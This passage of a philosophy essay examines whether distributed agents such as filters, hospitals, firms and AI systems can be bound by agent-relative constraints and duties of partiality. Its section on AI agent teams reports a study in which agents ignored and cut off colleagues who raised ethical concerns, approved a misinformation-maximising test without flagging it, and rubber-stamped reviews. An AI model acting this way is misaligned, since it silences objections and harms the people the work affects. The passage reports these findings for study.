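*For every filter p: p is good only if p's error rate stays within the tolerance.*

Here p appears again in the condition, so the standard is agent-relative. It applies even to a program with no mind, and to use it we only need to know which filter misfiled which message.

The threshold defines a good filter but isn't by itself a rule of conduct, so perhaps A should block the messages even if it then counts as evil. But the threshold is still an agent-relative standard, and the argument was supposed to show that mindless agents have none. The firm could also turn it into a rule of conduct by programming each filter to stay below 2% whatever happens to the others.

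The conflict disappears if the observables cover the whole system. At a level of abstraction that records only the combined errors, the four filters are a single agent. With the same 2% tolerance, this agent fails if A lets the messages through (2.5%) and passes if A blocks them (1.5%), so applying the threshold and minimising errors now lead to the same choice. This matters for a distributed agent because Floridi describes it at a level that leaves out its members, and a standard that applies only to the whole cannot forbid one part to do harm for the sake of the others.

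The conflict can recur on a larger scale. The firm's mail system might be able to keep three other firms' systems within their tolerances by exceeding its own. That sacrifice would be wrong by the system's own threshold, just as A's was by A's threshold. Enlarging the system removes the conflict permanently only when nothing is left outside it. Information ethics comes close to this because it is concerned with the whole infosphere, which may be why Floridi's theory looks purely agent-neutral when he writes about the infosphere but not when he writes about a mail filter.

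### Turning a constraint into a ranking

Even if we could judge a mindless system only by outcomes, its standards would not have to be agent-neutral. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that the distinction between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and other theories, and that confusing the two distinctions leads to serious logical errors. The argument from the receiver's side seems to confuse them when it moves from "only outcomes count" to "the same outcomes count for everyone".

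To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that reproduces its verdicts, so that an action is right whenever no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Dreier takes whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory and counts them as part of the outcome, which therefore includes the action itself as well as its effects. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad feature of the outcome.

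That is not enough to reproduce a constraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe, much like Ana with her van, can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Under a ranking that everybody shared, he should break it. Consequentializers therefore usually give each agent a separate ranking. The top outcome in Abe's ranking is the one in which he keeps his promise and the other two break theirs. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes a similar treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies.

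Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the method has limits. Brown takes consequentialism to mean maximising exactly one ranking of possible worlds, and proves that a theory can be put in this form only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available.

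Constraints fail the first condition. Suppose Abe and Bert each have to choose between the same two worlds, one in which only Abe violates somebody's rights and one in which only Bert does. A constraint against violating rights requires Abe to choose the second world and Bert to choose the first.

We could try to keep a single ranking by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But several different rankings would then give the same verdicts. When Abe chooses, only the order of the pairs containing Abe matters, and the same goes for Bert, so moving one of Abe's pairs above or below one of Bert's changes nobody's choice. Brown concludes that an agent-relative theory has no single thing called "the good" for everyone to maximise. Such a theory is coherent, but it gives each agent something different to maximise.

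The filters' tolerance, treated as a rule of conduct, fails two of these conditions. It gives A and B different instructions about the same outcomes, and it leaves a filter with no right option in a week when every available setting would misfile more than 2% of the mail. It does satisfy dominance. Brown invents a theory that does not, on which an option is right if it achieves at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. On that theory, an option worth 80 is wrong if the alternatives are worth 100 and 120, but right if they are worth 100 and 60. Under the filters' fixed tolerance, a 3% error rate is too high whatever the alternatives are.

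An engineer can still build an agent-relative ranking into a machine. The two bakeries' pricing programs already have such rankings, because each sets prices to raise its own bakery's profits. A constraint is only slightly harder to build in. Suppose an engineer gives filter A a penalty of 10 points if it exceeds its own tolerance and 1 point for each other filter that exceeds its tolerance. A's penalty would be 10 points if it blocked the messages and 3 if it let them through, so it lets them through. A can do this without any information about why its own errors carry a larger penalty.

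The size of the penalty determines what kind of constraint this is. If 11 other filters were at risk instead of three, A would lose 11 points by letting the messages through, so it would block them. Even with three at risk, it would block them if doing so had only a one-in-five chance of taking it over the limit, because the average penalty would fall to 2 points. No number of filters at risk could outweigh an infinite penalty, but if every option carried some chance of a breach, all of them would come out infinitely bad, and the calculation would give A no basis for choosing between them.

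The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who rewrite theories in this spirit "pragmatic" consequentializers. One of them, Seth Lazar, does so to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to duties that are not about producing good outcomes. He does not claim that the ranking explains why anything is wrong.

Other consequentializers, such as Douglas Portmore, take the ranking to represent what the agent *ought to prefer*. On this view, Abe ought to prefer keeping his promise, even if the other two then break theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. This justification doesn't apply to filter A, which has no preferences and no such responsibility. If A's errors should count for more in A's ranking, the justification has to come from the people who rely on A. For example, each department might need a filter that never sacrifices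 that department's mail for the sake of the others.

### Standards and reasons

A standard that people apply to a system, such as filter A's tolerance, is different from a reason that the system can recognise. Ana's promise gives her a reason that she can understand, weigh against other reasons and act on. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor makes a similar distinction between acting according to ethical principles and acting *from* them, and thinks robots may one day act from them, at least in limited situations.

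A system without a mind cannot recognise reasons, whether agent-neutral or agent-relative. A filter cannot act from an understanding that a promise is its own or that suffering is bad. But people can still judge it by either kind of *standard*, since they can count the filter's own errors as easily as they can count everybody's. On either reading of the conclusion, then, the lack of a mind does not favour agent-neutral standards over agent-relative ones.

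A system may meet a standard without having a duty to meet it. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that if robots are subject only to causal control, and not to institutional authority, they cannot occupy institutional roles in any deep sense. If they are not moral agents, that is itself a barrier to their having institutional rights and duties, because these so often depend on moral ones. On this view, the hospital's mail system can fail to meet a standard of confidentiality, but the duty of confidentiality belongs to the hospital and its staff. Floridi and Sanders's claim that software can be a moral agent would not remove the barrier, because their sense of "moral agent" is much thinner than Miller's.

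The standards we set for machines also need not copy people's duties. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject the thesis that we ought to program an autonomous system to do whatever a person ought to do in the same circumstances. They argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. One of their reasons is that people may act differently if they know in advance how the machine will behave. For example, a guard who burned the owner's money after a thief had broken in might do nothing but harm. But if everyone knows that a safe will burn the money inside when forced open, thieves may leave it alone, and the money may never be burned.

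The firm with four filters can therefore choose between two standards. A joint tolerance would allow A's sacrifice and produce fewer errors in that week. Separate tolerances would let each department rely on its own filter and make it easier to find a filter that needs repair. The firm might choose separate tolerances because it expects them to produce fewer errors over the years, in which case it would have an agent-neutral reason for an agent-relative standard.

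Separate tolerances are easy to apply to mail filters because each message passes through exactly one filter. A car may be in the lane because of a combination of the app, a closed road and the driver's habits. No one can set a separate standard for the company's routing system without a way to decide which cars it sent there.

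## Whether a distributed agent can be bound by constraints

A constraint on how many cars a navigation company sends down a lane applies only to what the company does, not to what drivers would have done anyway. Most constraints treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, and many treat intended harm as worse than harm the agent only foresees. Some legal scholars and philosophers think neither distinction matters for governments. If they are right, it is hard to see how either could matter for a distributed agent made up of a driver, an app and a set of traffic lights.

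### What a constraint presupposes

In a familiar example, a surgeon has five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy visitor could supply all five organs. Most people think she must not kill the visitor, even though the five will then die. The usual explanation is that she would be killing the visitor but only letting the five die, and that she would be using his body as a means of saving them.

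We can usually tell which acts are a surgeon's, but which acts belong to a distributed agent depends on where we draw its boundary. An observer can move that boundary by choosing a different level of abstraction. A hospital can also move it by contract, for example by hiring an outside firm to run its night shifts.

Moving an agent's boundary also affects what counts as doing harm. Roughly, an agent does harm by starting the events that lead to it, and allows harm by not stopping events that began elsewhere. Suppose one program at a water company opens a valve that will flood a cellar, and another detects the rising water but leaves the valve open. The second program, taken alone, only allowed the flood, but the company caused it because it runs both programs.

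A wider boundary can also have the opposite effect. An intruder who switches off a patient's ventilator kills her. If the hospital switches off a ventilator it has been providing, many people would say it stops treating her and lets her die. So if a contractor switches off the ventilator, whether he kills her or lets her die may depend on whether he counts as part of the hospital.

Intention looks even harder to find in a network. The standard example of the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs houses to terrify the population, while the other bombs an arms factory, knowing that people living nearby will die. We can tell their intentions apart because only the attack on the factory would still have worked if, by luck, nobody had been hurt.

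This test depends on how a plan works rather than on anyone's feelings, so we can apply it to some mindless systems. When a bakery's program cuts its price to £1.10 to punish a rival, the tactic works only because the rival loses money. When an app sends cars down a lane to relieve the main road, the plan would work just as well if the noise didn't disturb the residents. This difference matters if intended harm is worse because it uses the victim, since a program can use someone too. It is irrelevant to anyone who thinks intended harm is worse because of the ill will behind it. The test does require a plan, or at least a procedure for selecting one option over another, which thousands of drivers using rival apps don't collectively have.

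### The precedent of states

Governments are the closest precedent, because they too act through many people who may not share an intention. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that if each execution prevents about 18 murders, as one American study had estimated, a government that refuses to execute murderers may be doing a serious moral wrong, even if killing is normally forbidden whatever its consequences.

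Sunstein and Vermeule reject the obvious reply that an execution is something the state does, while the murders are something it only fails to prevent. They argue that a government cannot avoid acting. If officials must choose between two sets of policies against murder that differ only in whether they include the death penalty, one set will be in force either way, and keeping the existing one is as much a choice as replacing it. They think a court also acts when it refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, since the refusal gives the factory a legal right to pollute.

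Sunstein and Vermeule treat intention similarly. Government policy comes out of dealings between voters, legislators, administrators and judges. They allow that such a process might have intentions, but think the idea becomes "too attenuated to bear the moral weight often put upon it". Officials do not know the murder victims' names when they choose the policy, but Sunstein and Vermeule do not think that makes the deaths matter less.

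Finally, they argue that most modern deontologists let a constraint give way when enough is at stake, and that saving 18 lives by taking one is plausibly enough. They conclude that someone can resist the argument only by both distinguishing the state's acts from its omissions and denying that high stakes can ever override a constraint.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the deterrence studies highly suspect and also rejects the moral argument. Steiker accepts that governments have special duties, but denies that failing to deter a murder is morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing and, if the punishment is unjustified, also a distinctive kind of injustice.

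Steiker's argument is stronger. Individuals, like governments, cannot avoid choosing. A man who walks past a drowning child has chosen to walk on, and most people still think that drowning her would have been worse. A government differs in having a strong duty to protect people, which makes its failures to protect them more serious, but that duty does not cancel a constraint. Parents, for example, have a strong duty to save their own child, but they may not kill a neighbour's child to do it.

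*Killing in Good Conscience*, an article in the New Criminal Law Review, raises the further objection that if the state's duty is to minimise murder, the same logic would justify any injustice by the state that prevented enough other injustice. If the only question were which policy leads to fewer wrongful deaths, the state should hang an innocent man whom everyone believed guilty if doing so would deter 18 murders. Sunstein and Vermeule say that their argument does not depend on consequentialism, but without a distinction between what the state does and what it fails to prevent, they need some other reason to spare him.

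In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch takes as a premise the general claim that, for the law or the state, there is no morally significant difference between doing and allowing, or between intending and foreseeing. Enoch defended the part about intention in a 2007 article. In the article on luck, the premise helps to show that luck in how the law treats people is no different from ordinary luck that happens to have legal effects. For example, someone who fires at a rival and misses may get a shorter sentence than someone who hits. If the premise is true, it makes no moral difference whether the state creates such luck or merely lets it affect people's lives.

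Like a government, a navigation company has no neutral policy, but some constraints can still bind it. Its app has to answer each request with some route, and over millions of journeys every routing policy will contribute to some fatal accidents. A rule against ever contributing to a death would therefore forbid every policy and could not guide the company's choice. But the company can obey a narrower rule, such as never sending cars down a street that the council has closed outside a school.

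Steiker's reply is harder to extend to networks. At an execution, several officials aim at the death of a particular person. In a distributed moral action, by contrast, every contribution is neutral, so nobody in the network aims at the harm. A constraint on the network therefore cannot be based on the members' intentions and has to apply to something they do only together.

### A ward where everyone keeps the rules

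Suppose, for example, that a hospital has promised its patients that it will never stop one patient's treatment in order to treat someone else. At midnight, one nurse has six hours left on her shift. Mr Hale is already receiving a treatment that would take all six hours and raise his chance of survival from 10% to 60%. Three new patients arrive who each need two hours of treatment, which would raise each one's chance of survival from 40% to 80%.

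Triage software has a rule to rank every patient by expected benefit per hour of nursing. Six hours spent on Hale would save 0.5 lives on average, or about 0.08 an hour. The same six hours spent on the new patients would save 1.2, or 0.2 an hour. The software therefore puts the new patients first and Hale fourth.

A scheduler turns the ranking into a rota. Her rule is to fill the available hours from the top of the list and give every patient a slot. She gives the three new patients the night hours and Hale the first slot in the morning. Her screen does not show whose treatment has already begun.

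The nurse's rule is to follow the rota and never leave a patient without recording a handover. She sees that Hale's treatment is to pause until six. Doctors often pause treatment when a patient is improving, and she has no reason to think this pause is different. She records the handover and goes to the next bed, and Hale dies at four.

The nurse, not the software, stopped the treatment. She did not know that the hospital needed her hours for someone else, and the scheduler who reassigned those hours to other patients did not know that she was taking them from a treatment in progress. Together they knew enough to work out what was happening, but neither could do so alone, as with Alice and Bob and the missing car.

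Together, they stopped a treatment in order to treat others, which the hospital had promised not to do. The hospital therefore broke its own constraint. If independent firms with no common management supplied the software, the rota and the nursing, the same thing could happen to Hale, but no organisation would have broken a promise.

Whether the hospital *killed* Hale is less clear. It withdrew its own help, which many people would call letting him die. Its plan depended on his six hours but not on his death, and would have worked just as well if he had survived until morning. A constraint against intending a patient's death would therefore permit what happened, though the hospital's actual promise forbids it. Someone designing constraints for a system like this has to specify which step they forbid, because a plan can require the step that leads to a harm without requiring the harm itself.

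Someone may also be at fault. A careful manager linking the software to the rota might have asked whether the scheduler had information about which treatments were under way. If someone was at fault, Hale's death is closer to ordinary shared fault than to a distributed evil. The hospital broke its promise either way, because whether it kept the promise did not depend on whether anyone was to blame.

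The hospital could make the rota reject any change that takes hours from a treatment in progress. That night, the new rule would have led to 0.7 more deaths on average, the difference between 1.2 and 0.5. The promise is a constraint, and not just a method of saving lives, because it applies even when keeping it leads to more deaths. It would also forbid the hospital to abandon Hale in order to stop two other hospitals from abandoning their patients. The promise's requirements are less clear if the other two patients are in the same hospital as Hale.

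### One killing to prevent two

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using cases about separate people, such as Abe and the three promises. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes a person who can stop two others from each violating a victim only if she violates a third victim herself. If such violations are so bad, it seems paradoxical that she should not try to reduce their number. The usual answer is that her reason not to violate anyone is agent-relative.

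But, as with Ana's promises, we can state such a reason as either "minimise your own killings" or "do not kill". Both refer to the agent, and both require her to hold back here, but they can require different actions of a distributed agent.

Suppose A and B are driverless lorries that belong to different firms. B's brakes have failed, and it will kill two people unless A rams it, which would kill a cyclist. If A holds back, its firm's lorries kill nobody, so "do not kill" and "minimise your own killings" both forbid the firm to ram B. Now suppose the firms had merged that morning. The merged firm's lorries will kill two people if A holds back and one if A rams B. "Minimise your own killings" now requires the ramming, but "do not kill", applied to each of the firm's possible next actions, still forbids it.

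The merger changed nothing about the three people on the road. It is hard to believe that the cyclist could lose her protection because of a contract she had never heard of, and no easier to believe that she could lose it because an observer moved the boundary by choosing another level of abstraction.

The rule changes step by step in a larger case, where ten other lorries are each about to kill one person and A can stop them all by killing two people.

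| Which of the ten A's owner also owns | "Minimise killings" | "Minimise your own killings" | "Do not kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A must act | A must hold back (0 against 2) | A must hold back |
| Two | A must act | Either will do (2 against 2) | A must hold back |
| Three | A must act | A must act (3 against 2) | A must hold back |
| All ten | A must act | A must act (10 against 2) | A must hold back |

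When one owner has every lorry, the words "your own" no longer exclude anything. The rule's wording still refers to the agent, but in practice it requires the same actions as the agent-neutral rule. The same would happen to any rule of this form if the agent grew to include everyone. This is a reason to resist describing a whole society and its machines as one agent, at least for people who want that agent to respect constraints.

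"Minimise your own" can still be a sensible target. A haulage firm that services its brakes to reduce its own accidents is not harming anyone to improve its figures. The target becomes a problem only when the firm can lower its total by harming someone.

A truly unified agent would not face this choice if it could stop B, because it would simply do so. If a woman says that she must kill one person today because otherwise she will kill two tomorrow, the best advice is not to kill anyone tomorrow. But an agent cannot always undo what it has already started, especially if it is a large system, whose parts may be unable to reach one another.

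Frances Kamm discusses a case of this kind with only one agent. A man has set a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now save them only by killing someone else and using the body as a shield. Kamm thinks he may not kill the sixth person, even though he would be responsible for all the deaths either way. Christa Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) discusses the same puzzle. If constraints only required people to minimize the number of killings they themselves commit, he ought to kill one person instead of five, so the fact that the killings are his does not explain why he must not.

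One solution is to add the time of acting to the constraint, so that he must not kill anyone *now*, whatever he has done before. This works for one person, whose acts usually come one after another. But the parts of a distributed agent can act at the same moment, so the time does not distinguish A's ramming from B's crash. The constraint has to apply to each act separately, whichever part performs it.

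That does not turn every constraint on a distributed agent into a set of constraints on its members. No member of the hospital performed the forbidden act, because stopping a treatment to treat others required all of them acting together. But the hospital can still count each such joint act separately. It must not abandon Hale, even to prevent two similar acts in the ward down the corridor.

Kamm explains the constraint by the status of the victim, who is not available for others to use in this way. This explanation suits distributed agents because the cyclist's status does not depend on who owns the lorries. It also starts from the person on the receiving end, as Floridi does. However, Floridi evaluates the effect on those whom an action reaches, and death would be as bad for each of the two people in B's path as for the cyclist. Kamm holds that each person has a protection that others must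 respect, not that the world should contain as much of this respect as possible. A theory that judged only the final state of all three people would leave out this protection.

### Moral judgements in groups

If a constraint has to apply to each act of a distributed agent, it matters whether people or AI models still observe it when they work together. Psychologists have studied a related question using dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that these dilemmas set the greater good against a moral norm. Researchers call an answer that favours the greater good "utilitarian", whatever reasoning led to it.

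Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami compared people's individual judgements with those they reached by consensus after discussion. According to the study's highlights, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the consensus judgements were more utilitarian, but the discussion did not change what individuals thought privately. So people agreed to a group verdict that they did not necessarily accept. Groups also reported less stress than individuals after answering.

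A group can therefore approve of breaking a norm more readily than its members do. This may be because it cares less about the norm, cares more about the people it could save, or is less reluctant to take action of any kind. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, tested all three explanations by varying whether acting had better or worse consequences and whether it broke or followed a norm. The groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were. On this evidence, the groups still gave weight to the norm, but were more likely to approve of breaking it when many lives were at stake.

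In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six language models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. In one condition, a model considered each dilemma alone. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed it for six rounds, tried to agree, and then reflected privately. The models rated how acceptable the harmful action was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers ran each trial three times.

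The groups gave higher ratings than models did alone in "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a model alone had a 30% chance of rating an action 5 or higher, it would have about a 44% chance in a group. All six models gave higher ratings in groups, though GPT-4.1's increase was significant only in groups of three. The researchers found no significant change in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person and save many.

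The members of each group were copies of one model, so the shift came from something about the exchange itself rather than from bringing together different moral views. When Keshmirian and colleagues looked for the cause, they found different patterns in different models, so the six shifts may not have a single explanation.

These studies measure what groups find acceptable, but a group's approval does not make a wrong act permissible. In practice, checking how each member judges a case does not seem to be enough to predict how the group will judge it, whether the members are people or models.

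The dilemmas also don't test whether a constraint is agent-relative, because the threat to the five people in the usual trolley problem is an accident and not another killer. Researchers could keep the numbers the same and vary whether the threat came from an accident, a stranger, another member of the group, or something the group itself had started. If groups approved more often of killing one person when their own members were about to kill several, they would be following the rule "minimise your own killings". If the source made no difference, they would be either following an agent-neutral rule or refusing in every case, and their ratings would show which.

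### What teams of AI agents do

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied what AI teams produce rather than how they rate dilemmas. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles and a shared goal. In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team of AI programmers had to build a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

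With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. For the proposals, "ethics" meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, as judged by another AI model. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 22% of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, with each refusal counted as perfectly ethical.

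The sepsis task resembles the decision about Mr Hale. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the agents were supposed to keep down both the average cost and the number of sepsis cases they missed. The systems with the lowest average cost came mostly from teams, and they also missed the most cases. No rule forbade the agents to miss a case, so this was a trade-off between two goals rather than a constraint. But it shows how a concern can get lost when a manager divides up the work. Each agent saw only its own part, and requirements the manager had not written into that part tended to disappear.

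In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns. The other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents who had not objected. In one run of the news task, a programming agent proposed a way of testing the system that would maximise misinformation. A second agent had designed a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Unlike in the hospital, where everyone kept the rules, some members of these teams noticed the problem, but the teams had no procedure that made their objections count.

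The gap varies with the model and the task. With the later Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at about 0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general one with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. All five models date from 2025, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to later models.

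Even so, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a team will observe a limit because each member would observe it when working alone. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, because reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. This gives the hospital a reason to put its limit into the rota itself, where it can block a change, instead of asking someone to check the finished rota. Shen and colleagues leave constraints at the level of the whole organisation to future research.

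## Whether a distributed agent can owe more to some people than to others

The hospital's promise never to stop one patient's treatment for the sake of another protected everyone on the ward equally. Duties of partiality favour particular people, such as a parent's own children or a solicitor's client. Some explanations of these duties appeal to love or personal commitment, which a network of people and software may lack, while others appeal only to a role that somebody has to fill.

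### What partiality rests on

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) retells William Godwin's story of a burning house, in which there is time to save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, and he asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could justify doing otherwise. Most people would save their mother, and philosophers have defended that choice on several grounds.

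One ground for owing more to some people is the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny analyses love as a way of valuing a relationship, and Samuel Scheffler holds that people who value a relationship see it as a source of reasons. Scheffler adds that a morality with no room for partiality would go against our nature as "valuing creatures". In *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, Brogaard (2023) takes the stricter view that only loving relationships can ground duties of partiality, and that love between capable adults requires mutual desires. All three accounts require a mind that can value something. If Brogaard is right, a company's duties to its clients must have some other source.

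Bernard Williams defended partiality by appealing to the personal projects that give someone's life its shape. Stroud (2010), in *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, argues that moral demands apply only to agents, and that agents necessarily have projects, to which they give time and energy they could have spent on something equally worthwhile. Forbidding this would amount to asking agents not to be agents, so morality must permit them to give their own projects some priority. A strong preference isn't enough to count as a project, so a baseball fan who longs for the Red Sox to win but does nothing about it gets no special permission to help the team before needier people. Stroud adds that friends, spouses and colleagues often pursue projects together, and thereby form a "plural agent" with projects of its own.

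A company could have projects in this sense, but the argument can't start from an agent that meets only Floridi and Sanders's criteria, because they deliberately left goals out of them. Stroud also sets aside the question of when partiality is a duty, so the argument supports only a permission to be partial and does not show that a company *owes* its clients anything.

Promises and roles can create duties without affection. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that some of these commitments are tacit, like those between friends, and others are involuntary, like those to parents. Many deontologists think such commitments can bind even when breaking them would do more good. An accounting firm that has agreed to prepare a client's tax return must do so, even if spending those hours on a needier stranger would do more good. The firm needs a procedure for making and keeping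 agreements, but it need not be fond of the client.

A state's duties to its citizens are harder to explain, because most citizens were born there and never agreed to anything. Goodin points out that arguments from personal attachment apply only weakly, if at all, to ties as impersonal as shared nationality. If states do owe their citizens more, the reason is probably the position a state occupies.

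### Special duties as a division of labour

Goodin explains that position by treating special duties as "distributed general duties". Everyone has a general duty to help people in danger, but if a hundred bathers all swim out to one drowning man, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to rescue him. That duty comes entirely from the general duty and her appointment. Her strength as a swimmer is a reason to appoint her, but not the source of the duty.

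Goodin says the same about hospitals, where patients do better with a doctor of their own than with an equal share of every doctor's time. Suppose three doctors look after 30 patients, and a doctor needs ten minutes to read a patient's notes. The reading takes five hours in all if each patient has one doctor, and 15 hours if every doctor treats every patient. Assigning each patient to one doctor therefore frees ten hours for treatment, although it requires each doctor to put her own ten patients first.

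A distributed system can be partial in this way for agent-neutral reasons. For example, a program could divide patients among doctors and alert each doctor only about her own. The instruction "look after your own patients" is agent-relative, like a separate tolerance for each mail filter, but the reason for it is agent-neutral, because patients as a whole get better care. The program does not have to value any patient. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) describes a similar "assignment approach" to companies, which treats the distribution of their responsibilities as a set of pragmatic rules derived from general moral considerations.

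Goodin prefers this account to the view that a state is a club for mutual benefit. Such a club would have to admit foreign workers who contribute for years, and exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they will always receive more than they contribute. States often do the reverse, and Goodin thinks they are right to keep the people with disabilities. On his account, a state must look after everyone assigned to it, whether or not they are useful.

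Goodin's account also limits partiality. A lawyer may press her client's case as hard as possible only if the other side has a lawyer too, and a state may press its citizens' claims only if other people have a competent protector. When someone has no protector, such as a refugee or a patient whom a clerical error left off every doctor's list, the duty to protect them falls back on everyone. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often wrong.

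One objection is that this misdescribes loyalty. A son who visits his father in hospital because an efficient scheme assigned him that patient seems to have missed the point of visiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* treats genuinely special obligations as agent-relative reasons. By that standard, Goodin's special duties are not fundamentally special, as he admits. This is a serious objection to applying his account to families, but it matters much less for states or a hospital's rota, because nobody expects those to be based on affection.

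The account has more trouble when reassignment would do more good. Suppose a law firm has promised two clients that their lawyers will stay with them to the end. Halfway through, the firm finds that swapping the lawyers would raise one client's chance of winning from 50% to 70% and lower the other's from 50% to 40%. If the lawyers' duties are only a way of getting good representation to clients in general, the firm should swap them. Goodin would say that the lawyers cannot decide this themselves, because reallocation is a matter for "another forum". He could add that firms which swap lawyers lose their clients' trust. But the second client's complaint is that the firm made a promise to *him*, and that complaint would be fair even if no other client heard about the swap.

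### The parents' dilemma

Partiality can also be self-defeating. Parfit describes two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one, but not both. Suppose, for illustration, that each child faces a harm of 5 units that only its own parent can prevent and a harm of 8 that only the other parent can prevent.

| | Parent B helps B's child | Parent B helps A's child |
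|---|---|---|
| **Parent A helps A's child** | Each child suffers 8 | A's child suffers 0, B's child suffers 13 |
| **Parent A helps B's child** | A's child suffers 13, B's child suffers 0 | Each child suffers 5 |

Whatever B does, A's child suffers 5 units less if A helps A's child, and the same is true for B and B's child. If both parents put their own child first, each child suffers 8 units, when each could have suffered only 5.

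This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off. Here the parents follow common-sense morality rather than self-interest, and as a result each achieves less of what that morality tells them to aim at. Parfit stresses that he is not assuming that everyone should promote the same good. Each parent cares about their own child, and the outcome is worse for both children.

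Parfit concludes that we should revise common-sense morality for such cases. Ideally, everyone should do whatever would better achieve each person's own moral aims, so each parent should help the other's child. When some people will not cooperate, he asks the rest to give up their priority only if enough others do so too.

For example, suppose 20 parents can each spend an afternoon either teaching their own child, which benefits that child by 5, or clearing glass from a playground, which benefits all 20 children by 1 each. If six parents clear glass, their own children gain 6 each, compared with 5 if every parent had taught their own child. Six is therefore the threshold, and a parent who expects at least six to take part, including herself, should join in. She still makes a sacrifice, because her child would gain 10 if she taught the child while the other five cleared glass.

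The main reply is that common-sense morality was meant to guide individuals, not groups. Each parent did the best they could for their own child, so neither failed by its standards. Parfit answers that on most views morality is a collective code. A Kantian, for instance, could not rationally will that all parents favour their own children when this is worse for every child, including the Kantian's own. Parfit also argues that if the parents could talk to each other, common-sense morality itself would require them to promise jointly to help each other's children, because that promise is the best thing each can do for their own child.

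The point about promising is more persuasive because it does not depend on a disputed view of what morality is. It has less force when the parents cannot communicate. If A has good reason to expect B to favour B's child, Parfit's condition that enough others cooperate is not met, and A may favour A's child too.

Parfit makes an exception for parents' love for their children. Two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of six. Parfit thinks that loving parents may be unable to act otherwise, and that it is better on the whole for them to go on loving their children. He does not extend this exception to governments, because he thinks they should be able to give up priority for their own citizens when doing so would be better for all their citizens. The exception applies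 even less to software and companies, which have no parental love to protect.

### Two users on one platform

In one of Parfit's variants of the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners' lawyers make the choice, and if both put their own client first, both clients do worse than if neither had. AI assistants that bargain for their users can face the same problem.

Suppose Mira is selling a used kiln to Joe, and each leaves the bargaining to an AI assistant on the same platform. Mira has to clear her studio by Friday, and Joe needs the kiln for a class on Monday. If Joe's assistant learned of Mira's deadline, it could push the price down by £50 and save Joe £30 by booking a van early. If Mira's assistant learned of the class, it could push the price up by £50 and save Mira £30 on storage.

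An assistant that reveals its user's secret therefore costs its own user £50 and gains the other user £80. If both assistants keep their secrets, neither user gains anything. If both reveal them, the changes in price cancel out and each user is £30 better off. But whatever the other assistant does, each assistant leaves its own user £50 better off by keeping the secret.

#### The assistant

Mira's assistant should be partial to Mira. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) explain that such an assistant must advance its user's task without revealing what the user wants to keep private, giving in to pressure, or refusing legitimate requests. It can reveal private information even without naming a figure, for instance by remarking that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

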